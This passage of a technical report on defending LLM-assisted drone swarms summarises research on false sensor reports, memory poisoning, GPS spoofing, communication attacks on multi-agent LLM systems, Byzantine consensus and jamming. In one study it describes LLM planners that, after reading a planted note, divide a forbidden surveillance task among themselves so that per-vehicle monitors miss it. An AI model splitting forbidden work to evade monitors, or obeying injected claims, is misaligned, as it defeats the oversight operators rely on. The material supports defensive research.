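A scheduler could apply the same idea by keeping the figures that pass and replacing only those that fail. The obvious substitute for a failed path-loss figure is the value predicted from the drones' routes. In the simulation, a frozen path-loss figure was wrong by up to 3.1 decibels, while normal measurement noise is about 0.5 decibels. Homaei and colleagues suggest this repair but did not test it, so their result is evidence against one repair rule, not against detection in general.

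They also never ran the fallback for a whole mission with honest reports, so it is unclear how much of the remaining cost comes from the attack and how much from poor scheduling by the fallback. The other fixed rule, used in the link-quality test, had a cost of 34.4 packets without an attack, compared with 39.9 for the language model. An operator might reasonably ask whether a language model is needed to rank 20 sensors by three numbers.

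### Attackers who stay within the limits

The results against more careful attackers look reassuring, at 1.02 to 1.08 times the clean cost, but they need some care.

The attacker who altered only the backlog stayed so far below the limits that the average inflation was about half a percent, which was unlikely to do any damage. With the queue check switched off, the cost was 0.97 times the clean cost, so the experiment does not show how much harm the check prevents. Homaei and colleagues acknowledge that the result confirms their calculated limits but does not test them independently.

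The strongest attacker had its own copy of the scheduling model, Qwen3-8B, which is openly available. In each round it tried eight slightly altered reports on the copy and sent the one that led to the most damaging plan. This took 6,960 queries and 8.4 hours on a graphics card. On average it did barely more damage than a simpler attacker that skipped these trials, and in 14 of the 30 missions it did less, because the most damaging choice in one round sometimes helped the swarm later.

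Two missions went much worse, losing 47 and 57 more packets than under the simpler attack. Each increase is larger than the total normally lost in an entire mission. The neglect limit made no corrections in either mission because no sensor waited too long. This attacker also rarely triggered the fallback, which requires a rejection rate above 60%, because the queue check rejected fewer than 10% of altered rounds. The average of 1.08 is therefore little reassurance to an operator who cares about the worst mission.

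### False records in the agent's memory

In this system, each request to the model also includes the report, assignment and resulting cost from each of the last five rounds. Memory poisoning means planting false information in such a record so that it influences later decisions.

Homaei and colleagues had an attacker write a false record into the memory while leaving the current reports unchanged. None of the five defence layers detected it. The swarm followed the attacker's exact plan in 1.6% of rounds, the highest rate for any attack against the full defence, but it performed no worse than usual. The researchers cannot say whether the neglect limit prevented damage or the false record never pushed the model towards a harmful plan.

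The short memory probably helps, because each record drops out after five rounds. Agents with permanent memory face a greater risk. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that a single false entry can influence an agent for a long time. They also found that agents which save and retrieve more are easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover this attack. A swarm that remembers earlier missions, for instance to learn which sensors tend to fill up first, would be more like these agents.

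*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier studies for assuming that an attacker has direct access to an agent or its memory, which would normally require the user's credentials. It instead considers false inputs that the agent itself saves while working. An attacker could also corrupt a drone agent's memory this way, because the memory stores past reports, including any false ones that pass the checks.

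The energy prediction also uses the previous energy figure from this memory, so an attacker who changed both the memory and the current report might make them agree. Homaei and colleagues tested the two attacks only separately.

### How far the results carry over

All of these results come from simulation, and several features of the simulated field favour the defender.

The field is small, so path loss varies little and the permitted range is narrow. If the sides of the square field were 2 kilometres long instead of 100 metres, the upper limit would rise from 97 to 121 decibels, and an attacker could report a much wider range of false values without triggering the range test.

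Detection would then depend mostly on the signal check, but its predictions are unusually accurate here because the simulator uses the same formula to generate the true path loss. Trees, buildings and weather would make real predictions less accurate. If predictions were typically off by 4 decibels, the check would have to tolerate deviations of about 14 decibels instead of 1.7. The predictions also depend on the drones being where their planned routes put them, and a false satellite position could lead them elsewhere.

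The queue check depends on a limit for how many packets can arrive in one round. The simulator fixes this at four, but sensors in a wildfire or flood may suddenly produce far more data than usual, just when the operator needs it. If the operator keeps the limit at four, the software will reject accurate reports and may hand control to the fallback during the emergency. Raising the limit to ten avoids this, but an attacker could then triple the reported backlog of a sensor that receives two or three packets per round. If the reports had been false from the beginning, the check would not detect a problem until a drone visited the sensor.

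## Can one false or captured drone mislead the others?

One drone can mislead a whole swarm even if it isn't hostile. In simulation, a position error of 5 to 10 metres in one drone was enough to make other drones crash, although every message between them was genuine. Certificates and well-managed keys keep outsiders from posing as members, but they don't stop a captured drone that still has its keys. Drones that exchange ordinary language have a further weakness, because an uncompromised drone may pass on a false claim as if it had checked the claim itself.

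### How one drone's position error spreads

Drones that fly in formation without a central controller repeat the same steps many times a second. Each drone reads its own sensors, exchanges positions and speeds with the others, and works out its next velocity from the differences. In simplified form:

velocity = pull towards the destination + push away from obstacles and close neighbours + pull towards distant neighbours

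These terms often conflict. For example, a drone may have to leave the formation briefly to avoid a tree. Designers adjust the weight of each term until the swarm flies safely, but they usually assume that the reported positions are accurate.

*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) gives an example of how one drone's false position can make another crash. Five drones are making a delivery, and drone 5 is about to steer round an obstacle. An attacker sends false satellite signals to drone 4, which drifts off course. The gap between the two drones grows, so the formation rule pulls drone 5 towards drone 4. Combined with the other terms that steer the drone, this pull points drone 5 straight at the obstacle, and the push away from the obstacle is too weak to prevent a collision.

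Drone 4 doesn't hit anything, so an investigator who starts from the wreck will examine the wrong aircraft. Message authentication doesn't help, because drone 4 accurately reports the position its receiver gives, even though that position is wrong. Many defences built for single drones ignore position errors below 10 metres, because ordinary satellite positioning can be off by that much.

### Searching for the weakness before a flight

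Yao and colleagues built two programs that look for such attacks in a simulator before the real mission. Both use fuzzing, a way of testing software by running it on many varied inputs. The more general program, SwarmFuzzBinary, works like this:

1. It flies the mission without an attack and notes on which side a drone passes an obstacle.
2. It flies the mission again while deceiving a different drone from start to finish.
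3. If the drone near the obstacle now passes on the other side, some shorter deception should send it into the obstacle.
4. The program keeps halving the range of possible durations until it finds one that causes a crash.

The other program, SwarmFuzzGraph, first ranks the drones by how much they influence the others, using the method Google developed to rank web pages. It is faster, but it found weaknesses under only one of the two sets of formation rules the researchers tested.

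The table gives the share of missions in which SwarmFuzzBinary found at least one harmful attack. Each figure comes from 100 simulated missions.

| Formation rules | Position error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek | 5 metres | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek | 10 metres | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Olfati-Saber | 5 metres | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber | 10 metres | 75% | 99% | 100% |

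Without an attack, no mission ended in a collision. The Vicsek rules give keeping formation priority over avoiding obstacles, and the drones that crashed under attack hit the obstacle. The Olfati-Saber rules put avoidance first, but under attack drones still hit one another or stopped making progress, which also counted as a success for the attacker. The two rows of results are not a fair comparison of the rules, because the Vicsek swarm had to pass one obstacle while the Olfati-Saber swarm explored an area with 14.

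Larger swarms did worse, but they were also more crowded. Every swarm started within the same 50-metre range, so fifteen drones had less room each than five. A large swarm with wider spacing might do better.

These percentages are the share of missions that contain a weakness, not the chance that a real attack would succeed. The simulated attacker knew the formation rules, the route and the obstacle's location, and could deceive one drone without disturbing its neighbours. Yao and colleagues changed the positions in software instead of transmitting a signal, and they left out wind. Their drones relied on satellite positions alone to avoid collisions, and a drone with a camera or range sensor might have noticed the obstacle in time.

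The most direct use of the results is to retune the weights or the spacing before take-off. Once an attack had begun, a language model would hardly have time to help. The average harmful deception lasted about 8 seconds under the Vicsek rules. Under the Olfati-Saber rules it lasted just over 1 second, less than some models in the DroneServer study needed for a single turn.

### Checking where a drone really is

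One defence is a receiver that can recover the genuine satellite signal during an attack. Wang and colleagues describe SemperFi, a single-antenna design that does this with a filter. It protects a drone whether it flies alone or in a swarm.

A swarm can also compare claimed positions with distances that the drones measure themselves, for instance from the time a radio signal takes to travel between them. For each pair of drones:

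mismatch = | measured distance − distance between the claimed positions |

Suppose drones A and B are 50 metres apart and a false signal shifts B's reported position by 10 metres. If the shift is directly away from A, the claimed distance is 60 metres, a mismatch of 10 metres. If the shift is sideways, the claimed distance is √(50² + 10²) ≈ 51 metres, a mismatch of only about 1 metre. Drone A would probably miss the sideways shift, but a neighbour to one side of B would find a mismatch of nearly 10 metres. The check therefore works best when a drone has neighbours in several directions, and works poorly when the drones are in a line, such as along a fence.

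Ordinary errors also cause mismatches, so the software has to allow some. Receivers that are close together share part of their error because the satellite signals reach them through the same air. The difference between two positions is usually more accurate than either position alone, so a swarm is more likely than a single drone to notice a shift of 5 metres.

In the design by Wang and colleagues, software converts the mismatches into a probability that a drone is receiving false signals. If the probability is high, the software calculates the drone's position from its distances to trusted neighbours, then blends the result with the satellite position. The blending needs care, because a satellite position that is wrong by 10 metres still shifts the result by 2 metres if it has a weight of 20%.

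An attacker could not easily evade the check by deceiving the whole swarm at once. Receivers that pick up the same forged signal tend to calculate the same position, which contradicts the measured distances between the drones. But if the attacker managed to shift every drone's calculated position by the same amount in the same direction, the distances between those positions would not change, and the check would not detect the attack.

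### Keeping impostors out

An outsider may also try to join the swarm under a member's name, using a drone of their own or only a radio. The usual defence is an identity certificate, a small file in which the operator vouches that a certain key belongs to a certain drone. It works in four steps:

1. Before the mission, each drone receives a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key.
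2. The operator signs a certificate that links drone 7 to its public key.
3. When drone 7 asks to join, a neighbour sends it a new random number.
4. Drone 7 signs the number with its private key, and the neighbour checks the signature against the public key in the certificate.

An impostor can't use a copied certificate without the private key, and replaying an old answer fails because each challenge contains a new number. During the same exchange, the two drones should also agree on a temporary key for their later messages. Otherwise, an attacker could pass the challenge on to the real drone 7, return its answer, and then take over the conversation.

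A drone's movement can provide a second check. Wang and colleagues describe a protocol by Piana and colleagues in which the verifier tells a drone to move, measures the strength of its signal, and compares that with the strength expected from the new position. An impostor who is somewhere else should produce a different reading. The protocol repeats this over several rounds. If an impostor had a 30% chance of passing each round by luck, the chance of passing all of five rounds would be 0.3⁵, or about one in 400.

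Movement challenges take time and drain the battery. In open air, a signal weakens by about 6 decibels when the distance doubles, but by only 0.8 decibels when it grows from 100 to 110 metres. Trees and buildings can easily cause changes larger than 0.8 decibels, so the challenge positions have to be far apart. An impostor could also adjust its transmitting power to match the expected reading, although this is harder when it cannot predict the next position.

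### One key or forty-five

Drones exchange positions too often to repeat the certificate check for every message. They need shared keys for routine traffic, and the operator can either give the whole swarm one group key or give every pair of drones its own. In a swarm of n drones, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2,

which makes 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 for ten drones.

| For ten drones | One group key | Separate pair keys |
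|---|---|---|
| Keys in the swarm | 1 | 45 |
| Keys on each drone | 1 | 9 |
| Authentication codes needed for one report to all the others | 1 | 9 |
| What a thief can read with the keys of one captured drone | All the swarm's traffic | Only that drone's own traffic |
| Whom the thief can imitate to the rest of the swarm | Any member | Only the captured drone |

If each pair of drones in a swarm of ten shares its own key, capturing one drone exposes 9 of the 45 keys and leaves 36 safe. Capturing a second exposes 8 more. Pair keys add traffic because each drone has to prepare nine authentication codes for a report that all its neighbours need.

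The swarm can avoid much of this overhead by encrypting its reports with a group key and having each drone sign its own reports with its private key. All nine receivers can then check the same signature, and a captured drone can sign only as itself. Digital signatures are longer than authentication codes and take more computing, which may matter on very small drones. Anyone who steals the group key can still read all the reports until the swarm replaces it.

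### Replacing a key in flight

A swarm that loses a drone over hostile ground can't land everyone to load new keys. It also can't send out a new group key encrypted with the old one, because whoever has the lost drone could read it. The replacement has to travel under keys that the lost drone never had:

1. The operator, or an agreed group of drones, decides to expel the lost drone.
2. The ground station creates a new group key.
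3. It encrypts the new key separately for each of the nine remaining drones, using a key it shares with that drone alone.
4. The drones confirm that they have received it.
5. At a set time they all switch to the new key and reject the old one.

The switch to the new key in step 5 cuts off any drone that did not receive it in step 3, for example because it was behind a hill. If the others keep accepting the old key for a while to let that drone catch up, they also keep accepting the lost drone.

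The station can manage nine separate messages. For a swarm of a thousand, it can arrange the drones in a tree of subgroups, each with its own key, so that it has to send only about 20 encrypted keys instead of 999.

Separate pair keys are simpler to revoke, because the other nine drones only have to delete the keys they shared with the lost one. With certificates, the operator has to tell every drone which certificate is no longer valid, and a drone that misses the message will keep accepting that certificate. Certificates that expire after a single mission limit the damage.

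All of this depends on someone knowing that an attacker controls the drone. If the attacker takes over its software in flight, the drone may keep its place in the formation and show no sign of the change.

### Why a captured drone's signature stays valid

A hijacked drone still produces valid signatures because their calculation doesn't depend on who controls the drone. Storing the signing key in a chip that never releases it stops a thief from copying the key to another device, but an intruder who controls the drone can still make the chip sign false reports.

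A swarm can look for a false or captured drone by watching how each drone behaves. In the scheme by Wang and colleagues, a manager mixes small test tasks with the real ones, such as flying quickly to a given point, and records how late and how far off target each drone arrives. After each test it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the drone is working against the swarm. It keeps drones it trusts, rejects those it doesn't, and asks neighbouring drones about the uncertain ones. The scores neighbours give a drone rise slowly with good conduct and fall sharply after bad conduct, so a drone can't easily build up trust and then use it to attack.

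Suppose the manager initially puts the chance that a drone has been captured at 10%, and that a captured drone arrives late half the time and an honest one a tenth of the time. One late arrival raises the probability of capture to 36%, and a second raises it to 74%. The second figure is correct only if the two delays are unrelated, and they may not be, because a headwind or an ageing battery can make an honest drone late every time.

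The scheme also relies on hijacked drones performing poorly because they save energy for later attacks. But an intruder doesn't need to save energy. The scheme would fully trust a drone that flew every test perfectly and falsified only its camera reports.

### How many liars can ten drones tolerate?

The whole swarm must agree on some decisions, such as which drone leads or whether to abandon the mission. A hijacked drone can disrupt this by sending different members conflicting messages. Computer scientists call such a drone Byzantine, after a 1982 thought experiment about generals who try to agree on a plan by messenger.

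If one of three drones is false or captured, the other two can't reliably tell which one it is. Suppose drone A tells B to go left and C to go right. When B and C compare orders, C tells B that A said "right". B can't tell whether A gave two different orders or C is misquoting A.

The general rule dates from the early 1980s. As Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, state it, a method that guarantees agreement among n members when f of them are faulty exists only if

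n ≥ 3f + 1.

For ten drones, 3f + 1 ≤ 10 gives f ≤ 3, so the swarm can tolerate three Byzantine members. Exact agreement then needs at least four rounds of messages. If one honest drone returns home with a low battery, the remaining nine can tolerate only two Byzantine members.

The rule assumes that every drone can reach every other directly. In a mesh, where drones relay messages, the number of faulty members must also be less than half the network's connectivity, the smallest number of drones whose loss would split the network. Tolerating three faulty drones therefore requires a connectivity of at least seven, so each of the ten drones must be in direct contact with at least seven others. If the ten drones form a ring, each reaching only two neighbours, the connectivity is two and the swarm can't guarantee agreement with even one Byzantine member.

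The bound applies when a relay can misquote the messages it passes on. Digital signatures loosen it because a drone that gives two different orders leaves signed proof of both, and a relay can't forge another sender's order.

Similar arithmetic can set the number of accusers needed to expel a suspect drone. If at most three of the ten drones are hijacked, requiring four accusers guarantees that at least one accuser is honest. If only three were required, the hijacked drones could expel honest members one after another.

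Agreement protocols ensure that all honest members use the same value, but that value can be wrong. Yao and colleagues point out that these protocols don't stop their attack, because every member has already received the same false position from the deceived drone. When only one drone can see a particular field, nine others can agree on a false account of it. To check it, they need a second observation, such as a measured distance or an image from another drone's camera.

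### Can language models reach agreement?

Classical agreement methods specify exactly how each member of a group responds to the messages it receives. Experiments suggest that letting the drones' language models talk until they agree would be a poor substitute, although neither of the studies described here involved drones.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents try to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. The agents had no reason to prefer one number over another. A run counted as valid if all the honest agents ended on the same number and one of them had started with it. With no saboteur present, only 41.6% of 600 runs were valid. The rate was 67.4% for the larger of two small models, Qwen3-14B, and 15.8% for the other, Qwen3-8B. Warning Qwen3-14B that saboteurs might exist lowered its rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

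Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four saboteurs to eight honest agents. Success fell sharply even with one saboteur, mostly because the group ran out of time and seldom because it settled on a bad value. The voting rule may explain part of this. A run ended early only if two-thirds of all agents voted to stop, so with four saboteurs among twelve agents, all eight honest ones had to do so in the same round.

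A swarm can't stall for long, because its drones use up their batteries while they wait. The experiment allowed 50 rounds with two model calls each, which would take roughly one to five minutes at the median model speeds in the DroneServer study.

Anand and Pappas tried a simple repair. Before the model sees the numbers proposed by the others, ordinary software removes the f highest and the f lowest. They used 15 honest agents running a very small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and ran ten trials for each of the following results:

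| Saboteurs | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | Not needed |
| 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 4 | 30% | 100% |

Under the classical rule, agreement was possible in every row. The figure is higher for four saboteurs than for two, probably by chance, since there were so few trials. The filter also worked when the researchers set it for six saboteurs and fewer were present, so an operator needs only an upper limit on their number.

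The test was easy for the filter because the saboteurs didn't know about it and pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter cuts. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer saboteur could propose values inside the honest range. Larger current models might also agree more often without help. Still, a swarm has little reason to let language models negotiate a common altitude when a few lines of ordinary code can choose one reliably.

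### False claims in ordinary language

When drones exchange sentences such as "the east corridor is clear", each receiving model has to decide whether to accept them. Software can't sort sentences and discard the extremes, as it can with numbers.

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, tested an attack that alters only the messages reaching one agent in a group. A separate language model wrote the alterations and adapted them during the conversation. The agents ran GPT-4o and worked on exam questions and programming tasks, with no robots involved. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on biology questions in one of the two software frameworks tested.

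| How the agents communicate | Group gives the altered answer the attacker wants | Group refuses to answer |
|---|---|---|
| In a chain, each passing its work to the next | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| In a tree, with subgroups reporting upwards | 40.7% | 93.7% |
| All with all | 43.9% | 94.9% |
| Random connections | 51.5% | 89.2% |

The chain did worst against altered answers because no other agent could question what the victim passed on. Open discussion helped, but only against attacks early in the conversation. When He and colleagues altered the messages to the last speaker instead of the second, the attack's success rate in the group where all agents talked to each other rose from 43.9% to 95.3%. Discussion did little to prevent refusals, which would leave a swarm waiting in the air.

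An outsider could not carry out this attack on a swarm whose agents authenticate their messages end to end. But if messages are protected only on each radio hop, a hijacked drone in the middle of a mesh could open a message, rewrite it and send it on with valid protection for the next hop.

An attacker doesn't need to alter messages if they can persuade an honest robot to send false ones. In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues let an attacker speak to only one robot in a team of ground robots. In the fastest case, the whole team was breaking its rules after three rounds of conversation.

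Their later study, *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), included drones in one of its five tasks. Three simulated Crazyflie quadcopters and six ground robots patrolled a warehouse, each in its own zone. In one version of the attack, an outsider persuaded a robot to repeat an unsupported claim as its own report, for instance about the state of an area. In the other, the attacker fully controlled one member of the team.

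The researchers ran the patrol with two ways of communicating. In one, a central planner wrote an opening plan and the robots then talked among themselves. In the other, the planner stayed in charge and the robots reported only to it. The figures are the average number of robots that broke the zone rules. The outsider could affect all nine robots, and the captured member could affect the other eight.

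| Model | Robots talk, outsider | Robots talk, captured member | Planner in charge, outsider | Planner in charge, captured member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.8 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.8 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Keeping the planner in charge helped greatly against the outsider. When the robots talked among themselves, the outsider did more damage than the captured member, even though it had less access. Once an honest robot had restated the outsider's claim as routine coordination, the others tended to act on it. The restated messages would all have carried valid signatures from robots that nobody had hijacked.

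Huang and colleagues picked GPT-3.5 and Qwen3, which are old models, because commercial robot dogs use models from those families. The totals suggest only five runs for each figure, and the results don't separate drones from ground robots. Huang and colleagues also tested teams with no planner, which did worst on average, but those teams had different tasks, so their results can't be compared directly with those of the other arrangements.

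The robots crossed the zone boundaries despite instructions to respect them. A geofence for each robot, like the one in DroneServer, would have stopped them.

### Checking the claim as well as the sender

Huang and colleagues also tested a gate that checks each claim before another model reads it. If the gate finds no supporting evidence, such as an inspection record, it attaches a warning that the claim does not prove that an area is clear or that someone has given permission. With Qwen3 on three tasks, the average violation rate fell from 70.0% to 36.6%.

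In the warehouse patrol with drones, the gate reduced violations from 87.5% to 37.5% against an outsider, but only from 66.7% to 54.2% against a captured member. Each result comes from three runs. The gate only adds a warning, which the model may not follow. A fixed rule could instead keep a drone out of an area until an inspection record exists. This rule would not depend on the model's response to a warning, but it would delay legitimate drones whenever the record was late.

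*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, describes research on messages between robots as sparse. It says a receiver should establish who made a claim, whether that robot has the authority to make it, and whether independent evidence supports it. Signatures show only who made the claim. Ordinary software can check authority against a simple table, for example one that lets a camera drone report smoke but not cancel a no-fly zone. Independent evidence is the hardest to obtain because it usually requires sending a second drone to look.

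Checking messages and commands one at a time can miss a harmful plan. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) simulated three drones and a ground vehicle on a surveillance mission, each with its own language-model planner. The planners' orders forbade them to assemble a complete profile of a site without approval. After one drone retrieved a planted note, the planners divided the forbidden task among themselves. One collected coordinates, another took pictures, and the others gathered details of the site's communications and access roads.

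Each action was allowed, and the monitor on each vehicle reported no violation. A monitor for the whole swarm caught the plan with a rule that adds up what all the vehicles have collected within a set period:

violation = coordinates and pictures and communications and access roads, all from the same site, with no approval

When reports are missing, this monitor outputs "unknown" instead of an all-clear, so an attacker can't hide a violation by blocking the evidence. But Kekatos and colleagues assume that vehicles report their own actions truthfully, except in one exploratory test where an independent witness exposed a vehicle that understated its radio use. A hijacked drone could defeat the rule by leaving its pictures out of its report.

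### From a drone to the ground station

A hijacked drone can also attack the software of the machines it talks to. In *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station*, Laskov (2026) summarises a talk by the security researcher Nick Aleks on infecting one drone and using it to compromise other drones or the ground station, which already trust its messages. Laskov's post is short and reports no measurements, so it can't establish how often the attack works.

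Such an attack differs from a false report because the drone sends data that triggers a fault in the receiving program, causing the receiver to run the intruder's code. Signing does not protect against this either.

The ground station is the most valuable target in many swarms. It may run the host application, the tool server and the software that replaces keys. An intruder there could read the mission, give orders to every drone and receive each new key as soon as the station created it. Giving each pair of drones its own key would make little difference.

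A safer ground station would treat telemetry as untrusted data. A small, isolated program could check that each message has the right form before passing it on, and the keys could be kept in another program or a separate device. Amorim and colleagues tried the same idea in simulation by isolating a drone's network software from its autopilot.

Dividing the network can also slow an infection. *Firefighting UAV swarm study outlines AI inspection and cyber defence approach*, an article in International Fire and Safety Journal, describes Alotaibi and Alrasheedi's design for a swarm of six drones. Each role, such as thermal imaging or carrying supplies, has its own part of the network, and rules control which parts may communicate. One commander drone connects the swarm to the ground station. The researchers tested the network defences in an emulation on ordinary computers and reported fewer successful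 attacks, but the article gives no figures.

Under this arrangement, an infected camera drone would have to get through the commander before it could reach the ground station. The commander has a direct connection to the station and a trusted position among the other five drones, so it needs the strictest checks in the swarm.

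## What happens when a link is jammed or lost?

A drone that loses its command link carries out the response its operator set in advance, such as landing or flying home. Anyone who can jam the link can therefore trigger that response. Losing only the link to the language model is less serious if software closer to the aircraft already has the mission. In simulation, a drone completed a 38-minute survey even though the program that had started it was offline for four minutes.

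### What each loss leaves working

| Link lost | What stops | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Model link | New decisions from the model | Direct commands from the operator, telemetry, the tool server's rules and the autopilot |
| Command link | All commands from the ground, and telemetry | The autopilot, its failsafes and any mission stored on board |
| Coordination link | Shared positions, plans and changes of task | Each drone's own flight, and commands that reach it directly from the ground |

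An autopilot may not detect that the model link has failed. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* describes a timer that counts the seconds since the last heartbeat from the ground station. If the tool server keeps sending heartbeats while the model sends nothing, the timer never runs out. A multicopter that has just reached its waypoint would then hover until a person stepped in or the battery ran low. DroneServer acts on its own only when it is running a whole mission. For other flights, it would need a second timer that counts the seconds since the model's last message.

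Without the coordination link, drones have only their neighbours' last reported positions, which soon become outdated. If two drones fly towards each other, each at 5 metres per second, they close a 50-metre gap in five seconds. They need separate altitudes or their own sensors to avoid a collision. In a mesh, jamming one drone can also cut off others whose commands pass through it.

### Why deadlines can't depend on the model

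In the DroneServer study, the median turn took 0.6 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the model. Individual turns can take longer, with no upper limit, so nobody can guarantee that an answer will arrive in time to prevent a crash.

An emergency stop requested by the language model takes at least one turn, and cutting the motors takes two because of the confirmation code. For the slowest model, two median turns last 6.2 seconds, during which a drone flying at 5 metres per second travels 31 metres. Ramos Silva and Burke call the model-requested stop the weakest in their system and rely instead on the autopilot and a safety pilot's radio switch.

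A weak radio link adds to the time a drone waits for a hosted model's response. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports average response times of 1.6 to 2.8 seconds for three hosted models, with spikes above 4.7 seconds. The field radio in the study carried about 100 kilobits per second, so an 800-kilobit camera image would take another 8 seconds to send. Jamming would lengthen the delay because the radio has to resend damaged messages.

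Slow models also have trouble with moving targets. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten models steer a simulated drone towards objects seen by its camera. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which took 3.5 seconds per step, reached 87.5% of stationary targets but only 55% of moving ones. Gemini Robotics-ER 2, which took 2.0 seconds, reached 62.5% of stationary targets and 70% of moving ones. The results were broadly similar on real drones, where delay mattered even more.

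One slow model can delay every drone in a swarm. When Park and colleagues had a frontier model steer four simulated drones directly, each round of moves took about 7 seconds. They then used the same models as commanders, giving occasional orders to four faster models, one per drone. The fleet moved 29 times a minute instead of 8, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's success rate rose from 50% to 93%. This arrangement could also reduce the harm from briefly losing the commander's link, but only if the faster models run close enough to the drones to stay connected.

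### Keeping the radio link alive

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* cites real demonstrations in which modest interference cut a commercial multicopter's control link or forced the drone into a failsafe. Transmitting at higher power helps, but it drains the battery and makes the drone easier to locate.

Spread spectrum makes a signal much wider than its data requires. The sender combines the data with a fast code that the receiver also knows. When the receiver applies the code again, the wanted signal shrinks back to its original width, while the jammer's signal spreads across the whole band. A filter then keeps the narrow part that contains the wanted signal and removes most of the interference. The gain in decibels (dB) is

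gain = 10 × log₁₀(spread bandwidth / original bandwidth).

Spreading a signal over 100 times its bandwidth gives 10 × log₁₀(100) = 20 dB, so only about a hundredth of the jammer's power gets through the filter.

Suppose a drone is 1,000 metres from its ground station and 200 metres from a jammer that transmits at the same power. In open air, received power falls with the square of the distance, so the jammer's signal arrives (1,000/200)² = 25 times as strong as the ground station's. If the link uses spread spectrum with a gain of 100, then after the receiver removes the spreading, the wanted signal is 100/25 = 4 times as strong as the remaining interference, which is often enough for a simple command link. If the jammer is only 50 metres away, its signal arrives 400 times as strong, and the interference is still 4 times as strong as the wanted signal after the spreading is removed.

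Spreading also uses a lot of bandwidth. A link that needs 0.1 megahertz would occupy 10 megahertz. The protection largely disappears if the jammer knows the spreading code, so the sender and receiver should derive that code from a secret key.

Frequency hopping changes the channel many times a second in an order known only to the sender and receiver. If a jammer can block only one of 16 channels at a time and has to guess which, the link loses about one hop in 16 (6%) and can resend the missing data. Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk (2026), in *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication*, trained a program to choose among 16 simulated channels while a jammer tried to predict its next choice from earlier ones. The program learned to pick channels at random with equal probability, which ordinary software with a shared secret key could do without training.

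Directional antennas receive more strongly from the ground station's direction than from elsewhere. They have to stay pointed at the station as the drone turns, and they help little if the jammer is in the same direction. Large antenna arrays can adjust themselves, but they are too heavy and use too much power for small drones. An optical link would avoid radio jamming, but it works only if nothing blocks the beam.

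A second connection gives messages another route. In *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming* (Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues, 2026), a small ground robot kept two Wi-Fi connections open in different frequency bands. When a detector picked up jamming, the robot switched to the other connection in 0.141 seconds on average. Switching took 2.5 seconds when the robot had only one connection, because it had to disconnect before joining the other band. The faster switch reduced the robot's typical path error from 2.84 to 0.60 centimetres.

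This was a physical test, but the robot's interruption lasted longer than 0.141 seconds because timing started only when the detector raised the alarm. Barajas and colleagues used one simple jammer and acknowledge that a more capable one could follow the link from band to band.

Drones in a swarm can also relay messages around a jammed area. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drones to choose their relay positions under jamming. The network carried about 50% more data than it did with simpler positioning rules, and the drones almost never collided.

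### Learned defences outside the simulator

Several research groups have trained swarms to choose their own radio settings. In *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), simulated drones learned which channels and power levels to use against a jammer that reacted to strong signals. With enough channels, the drones performed nearly as well as perfect coordination would allow.

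Learning was less reliable in real flights. McManus, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing, Deployment and Field Testing of C2Stack for Networked Intelligent Software-Defined UAVs*, built drones with spread-spectrum radios and flew up to nine at a time. Software on each drone tried to learn the best receiver setting during flight. In one trial it settled on a single setting, while in another it still rated nearly all settings as equally good. Two trials less than 15 minutes apart also gave very different results. McManus and colleagues blame the constantly changing radio conditions between the drones. The drones' batteries lasted only about 15 minutes, so software that learned slowly might still be testing settings when the drone had to land.

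The same project was more successful at estimating a drone's distance from a source of interference. The software used routine statistics from the radio link and needed no extra sensor. Its estimates were most accurate at 80 metres and less certain at 40, so a swarm could use them as a rough warning to keep away from an area.

A dense swarm can also disrupt its own radio links. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments*, point out that interference between drones sharing a band is hard to distinguish from an attack. A swarm that mistakes its own traffic for jamming could change channels or abandon a mission unnecessarily. Small drones also have no standard anti-jamming test, so it is hard to say which defence works best.

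### Choosing what the drone does next

If the radio defences fail, the autopilot waits for a set time and then starts a failsafe. ArduPilot waits five seconds by default. The manufacturer DeltaQuad sets its drones to return after 60 seconds, according to its *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*. At 15 metres per second, a drone covers 75 metres in five seconds and 900 metres in 60. A short wait limits how far the drone flies without supervision, but it also lets brief jamming trigger the failsafe.

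PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes an additional pause for most failsafes. The drone holds its position for a few seconds before carrying out the chosen action, which gives the operator time to respond. The table compares the four main actions.

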